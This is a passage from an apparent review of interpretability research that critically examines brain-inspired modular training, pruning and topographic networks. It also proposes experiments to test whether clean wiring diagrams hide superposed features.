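The program used activation patching, which compares two runs of the same network. It first runs the network on a "clean" image, such as an 8, and stores the activity of every neuron. It then runs the network on a "corrupted" image that differs in one important way, such as a 3, which looks like an 8 with its loops open. The program repeats this second run many times, each time replacing one neuron's activity with its stored value from the first run. If the output moves towards the output for the 8, that neuron carries some of the information that distinguishes the two images.

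For example, suppose the network's scores (called logits) for "8" and "3" are 5 and 1 on the clean image, and 1 and 5 on the corrupted one, so the distance between the two pairs is 5.7. If patching neuron A changes the corrupted scores to 3 and 3, the distance to the clean scores falls to 2.8. If patching neuron B changes them to 1.2 and 4.9, the distance falls only to 5.4, so A ranks higher. Nainani's program kept the top k neurons in each layer as the circuit.

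To find a circuit for circles, Nainani paired 3 with 8 and 5 with 6. To find one for straight lines, he used pairs such as 4 with 9. He trained networks in five ways:

| Training | Logit difference, circles | Logit difference, lines | Connections left in the circle circuit | Search time, circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 13.7% | 95.4 s |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 4.5% | 94.3 s |
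| L1 and swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 3.7% | 94.8 s |
| L1 and distance | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 1.8% | 94.3 s |
| BIMT (all three) | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 1.4% | 93.8 s |

The logit difference in the table is the distance between the circuit's scores and the full network's, so lower is better. The figures after ± are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

BIMT has the best result in every column, but most of the improvement came with sparsity. The L1 penalty alone accounts for 86 per cent of the drop from 8.94 to 1.27 on circles and 99 per cent of the drop on lines. BIMT is clearly ahead of L1 on circles, but their intervals on lines overlap almost completely.

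The networks trained with swaps give a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. Swaps only rearrange an L1 network, so adding them shouldn't make its circuits better or worse on average. But with swaps, the logit difference was 0.39 lower on circles and 0.31 higher on lines. BIMT's lead over L1 is 1.07 on circles, well above these differences, but 0.05 on lines, well below them.

The confidence intervals don't capture this kind of luck, because Nainani trained only one network with each method. He calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing 500 images at random, measuring the result, and repeating this 50 times. The intervals therefore show how much the result varies with the choice of images, but training another network with each method might reverse it.

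The logit difference also depends on how large a network's scores are. If all the scores halve, the network classifies every image as before, but the distance between its scores and its circuit's scores halves too. Penalties shrink weights and may therefore shrink scores, which could explain part of the gap between the dense network and the others. Accuracy doesn't change when all the scores shrink by the same factor. On images of 3s and 8s, the BIMT circuit was 97.04 per cent accurate and the L1 circuit 96.08 per cent, which Nainani calls comparable.

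The smaller circuits are not strong evidence either. The dense network's circuits contained the same share of its connections on both tasks, as expected if the program always kept the same number of neurons and all the connections between them. In that case, a BIMT circuit has fewer connections because the whole network has fewer, not because the circuit uses fewer neurons. Nainani also observes that sparser networks produce sparser circuits.

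The program searched the BIMT network 1.7 per cent faster than the dense one. Nainani attributes this to a smaller search space, but a program that patches every neuron in turn needs as many runs on a sparse network as on a dense one of the same width. The BIMT network was also 1.7 per cent slower than the L1 network at classifying 500,000 images, although two networks of the same size should do the same calculations. Time differences this small may have nothing to do with interpretability. Training with swaps took almost 1.5 times as much memory and much more time.

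None of these measurements shows that the circuit detects circles. An 8 differs from a 3 by the strokes on its left side, so a circuit that only detects ink there would also separate the two. To test which of these the circuit does, a researcher could show the network a 3 with extra strokes on the left that stop just short of closing the circles.

Nainani says the biggest threat to the approach is that modular training might sparsify a network so much that all its neurons become polysemantic. Its subnetworks would then not be interpretable modules, even if a program could find them efficiently. He leaves experiments on superposition to future work.

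*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) provides better evidence for the distance penalty. It studies networks trained by reinforcement learning, meaning by rewards for good outcomes, and compares their structural modules with groups of neurons whose activity rises and falls together. The distance penalty and relocating neurons both made the structural modules more isolated, but the distance penalty was particularly important for making the modules match these groups. This suggests that the penalty makes a drawing of the network a better guide to which neurons are active together, though not necessarily to what they do.

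### Does pruning make units clearer?

Most of Nainani's gain came from sparsity, so it matters whether sparsity alone makes a network easier to understand. Researchers have tested this by pruning, which removes weights from a trained network.

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, pruned the image classifier ResNet-50. They removed a fifth of the weights at a time, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. They scored its units on images in which people had labelled every pixel with concepts such as colours, textures and objects. For each unit, they compared the pixels where it was most active with the pixels labelled with each concept. They counted a unit as interpretable if, for at least one concept, the overlap between the two sets of pixels was more than 5 per cent of their combined area.

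When Frankle and Bau pruned weights, the number of interpretable units stayed about the same until 16.8 per cent of the weights remained, then fell along with accuracy. Pruning therefore made units no easier or harder to interpret. Almost 80 per cent of the initially interpretable units were still interpretable after they removed 89 per cent of the weights.

Their score doesn't measure whether a unit has a second role. Suppose a unit is active on every dog and on an equal area of cars. Its overlap score for dogs is 0.5, ten times the threshold, so it counts as interpretable even though it is polysemantic.

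*Concept-Monitor* (2023) reports one case where pruning did help. After each round of pruning, the researchers reset the remaining weights to their random starting values. Some previously uninterpretable units became interpretable without any retraining, because removing the right connections made them respond to simple concepts such as colours.

von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, found almost no relationship in another image classifier, GoogLeNet. They used a score that estimates how easily an observer could recognise which images excite a unit, after seeing examples. The correlation between this score and the share of weights removed was 0.092. Networks that guessed almost at random still scored highly, so units can be easy to describe in a network that gets nearly everything wrong.

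The most thorough study so far is *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026), which examines vision transformers, models that classify images. Zhang pruned a model by 70 or 90 per cent, then trained it further (fine-tuned it) to recover accuracy. Because fine-tuning alone can change a model, Zhang also fine-tuned an unpruned copy.

| Measure | Original | Fine-tuned only | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
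| Modularity of the weights, compared with shuffled copies | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| How well neurons separate a class from other images (0.5 is chance) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Accuracy kept after disabling a random tenth of the nodes | 76% | 74% | 50% | 2% |

The weights became much more modular, but the neurons were no better at separating classes than those of the original model. Their score fell from 0.853 to 0.791, but it fell slightly more in a copy that was fine-tuned without pruning, so the drop can't be attributed to pruning.

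Zhang also looked for the smallest set of nodes, including neurons and parts of the model's attention, that could reproduce the model's decisions about a single class, such as whether an image shows an alligator. These sets, or circuits, contained 15.0 per cent of the nodes on average in the original model and 15.8 per cent in both pruned models. The circuits in the pruned models had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, but this was because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. They were no smaller as a share of the remaining weights.

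Zhang's comparison, unlike Nainani's, used circuits that reproduced their models' decisions equally well, and counted the nodes that someone would have to understand as well as the weights. Such details can change the results. For example, training the search on images sorted by class instead of shuffled increased the apparent difference between one pruned model and the original from 1.5 to 6.1 percentage points.

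Zhang's results don't settle the question for BIMT, because pruning removes weights from a computation that a dense network has already learned, whereas a penalty during training can affect what the network learns. Zhang suggests this difference may be why weight-sparse language models have smaller circuits. But the results do show that a reader of the diagrams can't infer simpler decisions from more modular weights.

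### A penalty that makes neighbours alike

Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) ran the closest published test of whether a spatial penalty reduces polysemanticity, in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*. They trained vision transformers on images from 100 classes, with units arranged on a grid, and penalised the sum of the squared differences between the weights of neighbouring units. This encourages neighbours to have similar weights but ignores the length of connections, so it isn't a wiring-length penalty.

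The penalty barely changed how selective single neurons were. On a scale where 1 means that a neuron responds to only one class, average selectivity was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with it.

Ranka and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on each network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. With the penalty, the average number of active features fell from 1,274 to 1,134, which they present as a sign of less superposition. But accuracy also fell, from 61.2 to 59.6 per cent, and differences in accuracy explained 72 per cent of the variation in the number of active features across their nine networks. The feature counts also don't fit their description of the autoencoder, which has 2,048 features and allows only 32 to be active at once. If over half the features are active at a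 time, the autoencoder hasn't found a sparse description.

Their main positive result is about groups of units. For each class, they picked the 16 units that responded most strongly to it, then copied these units' activity from an image of that class into a run on another image. In networks trained with the penalty, this affected the class's score 2.79 times as much as copying 16 random units, compared with 1.68 times in networks trained without it. A small group of units therefore had more influence over each decision in the penalized networks.

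A person looking at the grid would struggle to find these groups. Ranka and colleagues chose the units by activity, not position, and the units were on average 9.95 grid steps apart, compared with 10.62 expected by chance.

### Can people predict what a small network will do?

All of these scores are computed automatically, but clean diagrams are supposed to be useful because people can read them. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Nainani tested this by asking people to predict a network's behaviour.

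Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test with 1,000 people, though without wiring diagrams, in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. Each person received a worksheet that set out a small model as a series of multiplications and additions, and used it to calculate the model's yes-or-no answer for one input. The researchers then changed the input slightly and asked for the new answer, without giving space to redo the calculation. They designed the questions so that guessing would be right half the time.

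The analysis covered the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried. For a tiny neural network, 60 per cent got the first answer right and 54 per cent the second, which was not reliably better than guessing. Only 36 per cent got both right, compared with 64 per cent for decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions.

These people had every weight and bias in front of them, so missing information wasn't the problem. But they weren't specialists, and a list of sums may be a worse way to present a network than a picture. A good diagram might help people see which inputs matter without doing the arithmetic. The experiment could test this, because it measures understanding by whether people can predict answers they haven't seen.

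### A direct test for superposition under a clean diagram

No published study seems to have tested directly whether networks trained with a wiring-length penalty have superposed features behind their clean diagrams. A direct test would need data with known sparse features that outnumber the neurons, and networks trained on that data with and without the penalty. The features must be known because, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) explains, measuring superposition directly requires a map of which neurons represent which features, and researchers have such a map only in controlled settings.

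A good starting point is the network described earlier, whose 50 neurons compute the ReLU of 100 inputs, each active 2 per cent of the time. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, have already worked out most of how it works. Given a list of which neurons each feature uses, they rebuilt it from three numbers: one value for all the strong input weights, one for all the faint ones, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was only 1.13 times the original's. The network has only 10,000 weights, so training hundreds of copies would take little compute.

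Researchers could train copies with no penalty, with L1, with L1 and distance, and with BIMT. They would need several penalty strengths and at least ten random starting points for each. They should compare networks that are equally accurate. The loss should be the fourth power of the error, because with squared error even the unpenalised network ignores half the features.

The choice of task could predetermine the result. In this network, each feature has its own input, and a distance penalty discourages such features from sharing a neuron. A fair test would also include features that depend on the same inputs, such as "warmer than normal" and "colder than normal" in the thermometer example, because the penalty encourages those features to share neurons.

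*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) reports that spreading a fixed number of weights over more neurons reduces interference between features. BIMT may increase this interference if it leaves many neurons idle and concentrates the features in the rest. Some of the networks should therefore have more neurons than features, to show whether features still share neurons when each could have its own.

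To count features per neuron, a researcher can switch on one feature at a time and record which neurons respond. A feature should count towards a neuron's total only if removing the neuron also changes that feature's output. In the unpenalised network, the count should be about 11.

This count alone doesn't measure superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways a neuron can respond to several features without superposition, including the rotated features described earlier. Researchers should therefore also divide the number of features the network handles well by the number of active neurons. The unpenalised network scores 2 on this measure. If a penalised network scores 1 by ignoring 50 features, its diagram is cleaner only because the network does less.

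The penalty will probably interfere with how this network encodes features. If a feature's neurons lie at random positions in a layer of width 2, its connections run 0.67 sideways on average. With rows 0.5 apart, they are more than twice as long as a vertical connection. The penalty should pull each feature's neurons closer together, so nearby features will share more of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that such overlap increases the loss. When they rebuilt networks with random sets of neurons, the loss was 1.90 times the trained network's. Rearranging the sets to overlap less reduced it to 1.36 times. A network under a strong penalty may therefore have to accept larger errors, drop features or give features their own neurons.

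**Recovering the features.** Next, researchers could train a sparse autoencoder on each network's activity and check whether it finds the known features. This check is essential because other tests can be misleading. Shi and colleagues describe work in which autoencoders whose features barely moved from their random starting directions scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

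Parameter decomposition would be a useful second method because it shows which weights process the features that an autoencoder finds in a network's activity. It splits the weights into components, each of which the network needs for only some inputs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reports that the method recovered the known mechanisms in toy models of superposition, including one where an earlier method had failed.

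**Removing neurons alone and together.** If features share neurons, removing one neuron should damage more than the feature it is labeled with, but the damage can stay hidden until several neurons are removed. Suppose each of 100 features uses five of the 50 neurons, and the output can tolerate a feature losing one of its five neurons but not two. Removing any single neuron then changes nothing, but removing two silences every feature that uses both, which is 0.8 features per pair on average.

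In the last measurement, people would predict the network's answers to new inputs using only the labelled drawing. This is the closest of the measurements to what a reader of diagrams wants to do. The questions should include pairs of features that never occurred together in training, and cases where the researcher has removed a neuron. If half the right answers are "yes", guessing would score about 50 per cent on average, and with 400 independent answers, a score above about 55 per cent would be unlikely to come from guessing.

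One group of readers could see the BIMT diagram, and another could see a diagram of an L1 network whose neurons the researchers rearranged after training to shorten the lines. If both groups do equally well, the benefit comes from sparsity and layout, and engineers could get it without a distance penalty. A simple program could take the same test using only the colours and thickness of the visible lines. Comparing its score with the readers' scores would show how much of the information in the drawing people can use.

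The results would point in different directions depending on whether the diagram is a good guide or features are sharing neurons behind it:

| Measurement | If the diagram is a good guide | If it hides superposed features |
|---|---|---|
| Features handled well per active neuron | about 1, with few features dropped | clearly above 1 |
| Features found by the autoencoder or decomposition | each matches one neuron or one visible group | several depend on the same neurons |
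| Removing one neuron | only the labelled feature gets worse | unrelated features get worse too, or nothing changes |
| Removing several neurons | only their labelled features get worse | features fail that survived each single removal |
| Predictions from the drawing | right for new combinations of features | right for single features, wrong for combinations |

The result may well differ between tasks. If only features with the same inputs share neurons, a reader could trust a BIMT diagram to show which inputs affect which outputs, but not what a single neuron does.

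Researchers could then repeat the test with features that come from real text. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model with a layer of 8,192 sparsely active neurons. The researchers trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to copy this layer, with a normalised error of 7.8 per cent. They did this to study how polysemantic neurons arise when a network has to compress many features. Adding a wiring-length penalty to the smaller layer would show whether the penalty separates those features or only shortens the connections they share.

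## Does the approach carry over to large networks?

Nobody seems to have published a large language model trained with a wiring-length penalty. Liu and colleagues never claimed that BIMT would work at that scale. They tested it on toy problems, with networks small enough to draw, and left it to later work to test whether fine-tuning a language model with BIMT would make it easier to interpret. Their closest test was the two-layer transformer that learned a slope from an example. Current language models are also transformers, so the obstacles that required changes to BIMT for this small network would also arise in a large one.

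### Three obstacles in a two-layer transformer

A transformer carries a list of numbers, called the residual stream, from block to block for each position in the text. In Liu and colleagues' network, the list has 32 numbers. Each block computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. The direct path that carries the list past each block is called a residual connection. Liu and colleagues treat every weight matrix, including those that compute attention, as a layer of connections, so BIMT can penalise the weights as before, but moving the neurons is harder.

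In an ordinary layered network, BIMT can reorder each layer separately. In a transformer, all blocks share one residual stream, so moving a number in one block moves it in all of them. Suppose the stream has four numbers, a, b, c and d, spaced one unit apart in a row. Hidden neurons in the first block combine a with b and c with d, those in the second combine a with c and b with d, and those in the third combine a with d and b with c. If a hidden neuron sits between its two inputs, its sideways wiring is as long as the distance between them. If each block could have its own order, all six pairs could be neighbours, and the total length would be 6. The six pairs are every possible pair, so with one shared order the total is 10 however the numbers are arranged.

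Attention layers restrict the swaps further because they usually have several heads that work independently. A neuron can only swap with others in its own head, though whole heads can also trade places. In a layer of 784 neurons with 16 heads, each neuron can swap with 48 others instead of 783. Liu and colleagues' transformer had only one head per layer, so their experiment didn't test the effect of this restriction.

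The last obstacle is LayerNorm, an operation in most transformers that subtracts the average of a list from each number and divides by the spread. Liu and colleagues removed it because it works against sparsity. For example, if one of 32 neurons has an activity of 32 and the others are silent, LayerNorm's basic step turns the 32 into 5.6 and each 0 into −0.18, so the silent neurons become active. LayerNorm could also let the penalty fall without removing any connections. If all the weights that write to the stream shrink by half, the stream shrinks by half, but LayerNorm's output stays the same.

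Liu and colleagues report that their two-layer network worked fine without LayerNorm, though they hope to find a more principled solution than removing it. Normalisation helps stabilise the training of deep networks, so removing it from a model with dozens of layers would be a much bigger change.

### What swapping costs

The only measurements of the extra training time and memory BIMT needs come from the digit networks in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The swaps caused most of the extra training time and raised memory use by almost half. Nainani had instead expected the extra memory to come from storing the neurons' coordinates and the slowdown from calculating distances.

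The slowdown in the digit networks may not carry over to large models. Evaluating one swap in a layer of n neurons requires recalculating the wiring-length penalty for about 4n connections, so testing k neurons against all the others takes about 4kn² multiplications. Training on one token (a word or part of a word) takes about 3n² multiplications for each n × n weight matrix. With k = 30, a round of swaps takes about as much computation as training on 40 tokens, while a single training step for a language model often covers tens of thousands. BIMT also searches for swaps only once every 200 steps. The digit networks probably slowed down because their ordinary training steps take so little computation, and perhaps also because the code tests swaps one after another.

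By this rough estimate, the time spent on swaps is a smaller obstacle than the shared order of the residual stream, which limits how much swaps can achieve however long the search runs. The drawings would also be crowded. A single matrix linking two lists of 784 numbers has about 615,000 weights, and even if only one in a hundred survived training, its diagram would have about 6,000 lines.

### Maps of units instead of wires

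Researchers have applied spatial layout to larger image and language models, but they draw the units instead of the connections. They place the units on a flat sheet and colour each one by what it responds to, for example red for verbs and blue for nouns. These topographic networks are modelled on the brain's cortex, where neighbouring cells tend to respond to similar things. The maps stay readable with thousands of units because they leave out the wiring.

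The best-known family is the topographic deep artificial neural network (TDANN), which Margalit and colleagues developed in its current form in 2024. According to *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, these models use the image network ResNet-18, learn from photographs without labels, and have a position for every unit before training starts. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, applied the same idea to language. For pairs of nearby units, they calculate r, the correlation between the two units' activity over a batch of text, and d, which is larger the closer the units are. The extra loss is

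spatial loss = ½ × (1 − correlation between r and d)

For three units in a row, if neighbours correlate at 0.8 and the two end units at 0.2, closeness and similarity match perfectly and the loss is 0. Swapping the two correlations makes the loss 1. Correlations of 0.02 and 0.01 also give a loss of 0 because only the pattern counts, so a low loss doesn't mean that neighbours are very alike.

Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, compare weights instead of activity. They arrange a layer's units on a sheet, so that the weights from any one input form a picture, with one pixel per unit. They then blur each picture and reward the network for weights that look the same before and after:

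loss = −(average cosine similarity between each picture and its blurred copy)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two pictures differ only in overall strength. This loss alone would be lowest if all the units in a layer had identical incoming weights, and only the task prevents that. Deb and colleagues found that activity varied in fewer independent ways in smoother sheets, so units repeated each other more.

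Neither loss penalizes wiring length. Rathi and colleagues call smoothness a proxy for it, because units with similar responses probably need to communicate, so placing them close together shortens the wiring. But their loss doesn't depend on the weights, and TopoLM keeps the full connectivity of an ordinary transformer. They also shuffle the positions separately in each layer, since otherwise the model lowers the loss by copying one spatial pattern through the whole network. This shuffling makes the length of a line drawn between two layers meaningless.

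A wiring-length penalty and a smoothness loss can conflict. Suppose one unit in a recurrent network strongly inhibits another, so that the second is quiet whenever the first is active. The penalty favours placing them side by side, while the smoothness loss favours keeping them apart.

*End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* separates the two ideas experimentally. Its image networks have units that connect only to a small patch of the layer below, and a loss that rewards neighbouring units for having similar weights. Networks with both features developed smooth maps of edge orientation and clusters for object categories, but networks with only the short connections developed neither, so the maps came from rewarding similarity.

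*TopoLM* describes one language model that does restrict connections, a version of BERT from *Topoformer* (2025). *Topoformer* reports that this model became topographic when its attention layers had only local connections, without losing much performance. However, the limit on which units can connect is fixed, and training doesn't penalize longer connections within that limit more than shorter ones.

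### How large the networks are and what the maps cost

The largest successor is Topo-Omni, which AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters that handles images, sound and text. They placed the units of all its layers on one continuous sheet and fine-tuned it on 4,364 videos with almost the same spatial loss as TopoLM.

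| Network | What the extra loss rewards | Size | Performance with the extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDANN | nearby units that respond alike | ResNet-18 | 6 per cent lower accuracy on photographs |
| TopoNets | neighbours with similar incoming weights | ResNet-18 and larger image models; language models with 125 million parameters | 3 per cent lower accuracy on photographs (ResNet-18) |
| TopoLM | nearby units that respond alike | 12 blocks, 784 units wide | grammar test 0.71 (0.76 without); language tasks 0.68 (0.65 without) |
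| Topo-Omni | nearby units that respond alike | about 3 billion parameters | 43.8 per cent on questions about images and sound (43.7 without) |

The drop in performance depends on how strongly the researchers apply the loss. At the strongest setting Deb and colleagues tried, the accuracy of their ResNet-18 fell by 25 per cent. The averages in the table can also obscure small drops in performance. TopoLM did better than its ordinary counterpart on the language tasks, but its next-token prediction error was 3.075, against 2.966 for the counterpart, so it typically gave the correct token a probability about 10 per cent lower.

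### Does a smooth map say what the network computes?

A map of preferences shows which inputs make a unit most active, but not what later layers do with that activity. The preferences can also be much weaker than the colours make them look.

Rathi and colleagues measured how clustered their verb and noun maps were with Moran's I, the score of similarity between neighbours also used in the study of networks with brain geometry. TopoLM scored 0.48 and the ordinary model 0.11. When they blurred the activity to imitate a brain scanner, which averages over many neurons, the scores rose to 0.81 and 0.60. So blurring alone made the ordinary model, which had no spatial training, look clearly organised.

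The restricted BERT model is a more striking case. On one set of verbs and nouns, its map scored about 0.6 for smoothness before any blurring, even though none of its units had a statistically significant preference for either.

A patch can also change with the words used to find it. TopoLM's verb and noun patches were clear for concrete words (0.80) and faint for abstract ones (0.23). If a reader found the patch with concrete words and labelled it "verbs", the label would be a poor guide to how the network handles abstract verbs. Rathi and colleagues count this difference as a success because an earlier study found the same difference in people's brains. They aimed to model the brain and judged the patches mainly by comparing them with brain scans.

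Topo-Omni's maps include regions for faces, scenes, speech, language and reasoning about other people's beliefs, but these regions vary widely in selectivity. AlKhamissi and colleagues report a selectivity score (d′) of 0.36 for the face region and 1.39 for the language region. If d′ has its usual meaning (the difference between two averages, in standard deviations) and responses follow bell curves, the face region would respond more strongly to a face than to something else about 60 per cent of the time, and the language region would respond more strongly to a sentence than to a list of non-words about 84 per cent of the time.

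### Checking the maps by intervention

As well as comparing maps, AlKhamissi and colleagues intervened on the regions. In the face region of the model's vision part, they suppressed the tenth of units that were most selective for faces. The model then almost never identified faces, but it still recognised most bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units for bodies, scenes or objects left face recognition almost intact. When they instead boosted 15 per cent of the face units, the model reported a face for nearly every image.

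This is good evidence that the face units influence the model's answers about faces. It is weaker evidence that they handle only faces, because the researchers suppressed them by subtracting the average difference between their activity for faces and for everything else. If one of these units also becomes more active for curved edges, subtracting a fixed amount lowers its activity but leaves the variation with curvature in place, so later layers can still use it. Setting the unit to zero would remove both signals and could reveal the second function.

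The intervention also doesn't show that the spatial loss created the face units. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that similar ablations work in models without topography. In their account, the loss adds a compact target, which matters to neuroscientists who want to imitate electrical stimulation of one spot in a real brain.

The sheet's construction gives another reason to doubt that the loss changed the computation. After each layer, a matrix mixes the layer's activity into new units on the sheet, and a reverse matrix converts the result back before the next layer. As long as the mixing loses no information, the network computes the same thing whatever the mixture is. Training could therefore smooth the map just by finding better mixtures, much as BIMT's swaps tidy a diagram without changing the function. This may be why any drop in performance was too small to measure. Fine-tuning may also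 have changed the model itself, but we can't tell from a smooth map alone whether it did.

Two other studies intervened on smaller topographic networks. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), researchers activated the face-selective units of a topographic vision model while it processed other objects. Reconstructed images of what the model represented then shifted towards faces, although the researchers judged this by eye. Ranka and colleagues found that copying the activity of a few selected units had more effect in networks trained with a spatial penalty. In a smaller transformer with four layers, the effect never exceeded 1.42 times that of random units, compared with 2.79 times in the larger network. The smaller network also differed in width, accuracy and training, so depth may not explain the weaker effect. Their penalty shares the name TopoLoss with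 Deb and colleagues' loss but has a different formula, so TopoNets may behave differently.

Deb and colleagues call one test of their TopoNets "lesioning," but they removed the smallest weights regardless of location. TopoNets kept their performance better than ordinary networks did. This shows that small weights matter less in TopoNets, which is useful for compressing a model, but it doesn't show what any particular patch of the map does.

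### Sparse wiring without positions

The largest test of sparse wiring, by Gao and colleagues, did not use positions or maps. They compared weight-sparse transformers with dense models that predicted text about equally well, and searched both for the smallest circuits that could do simple tasks. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller on average. When the researchers removed only a circuit's few nodes, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can also be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. These results came from sparsity without a distance penalty, so a wiring-length penalty for language models would have to make circuits easier to understand than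 sparsity alone does.
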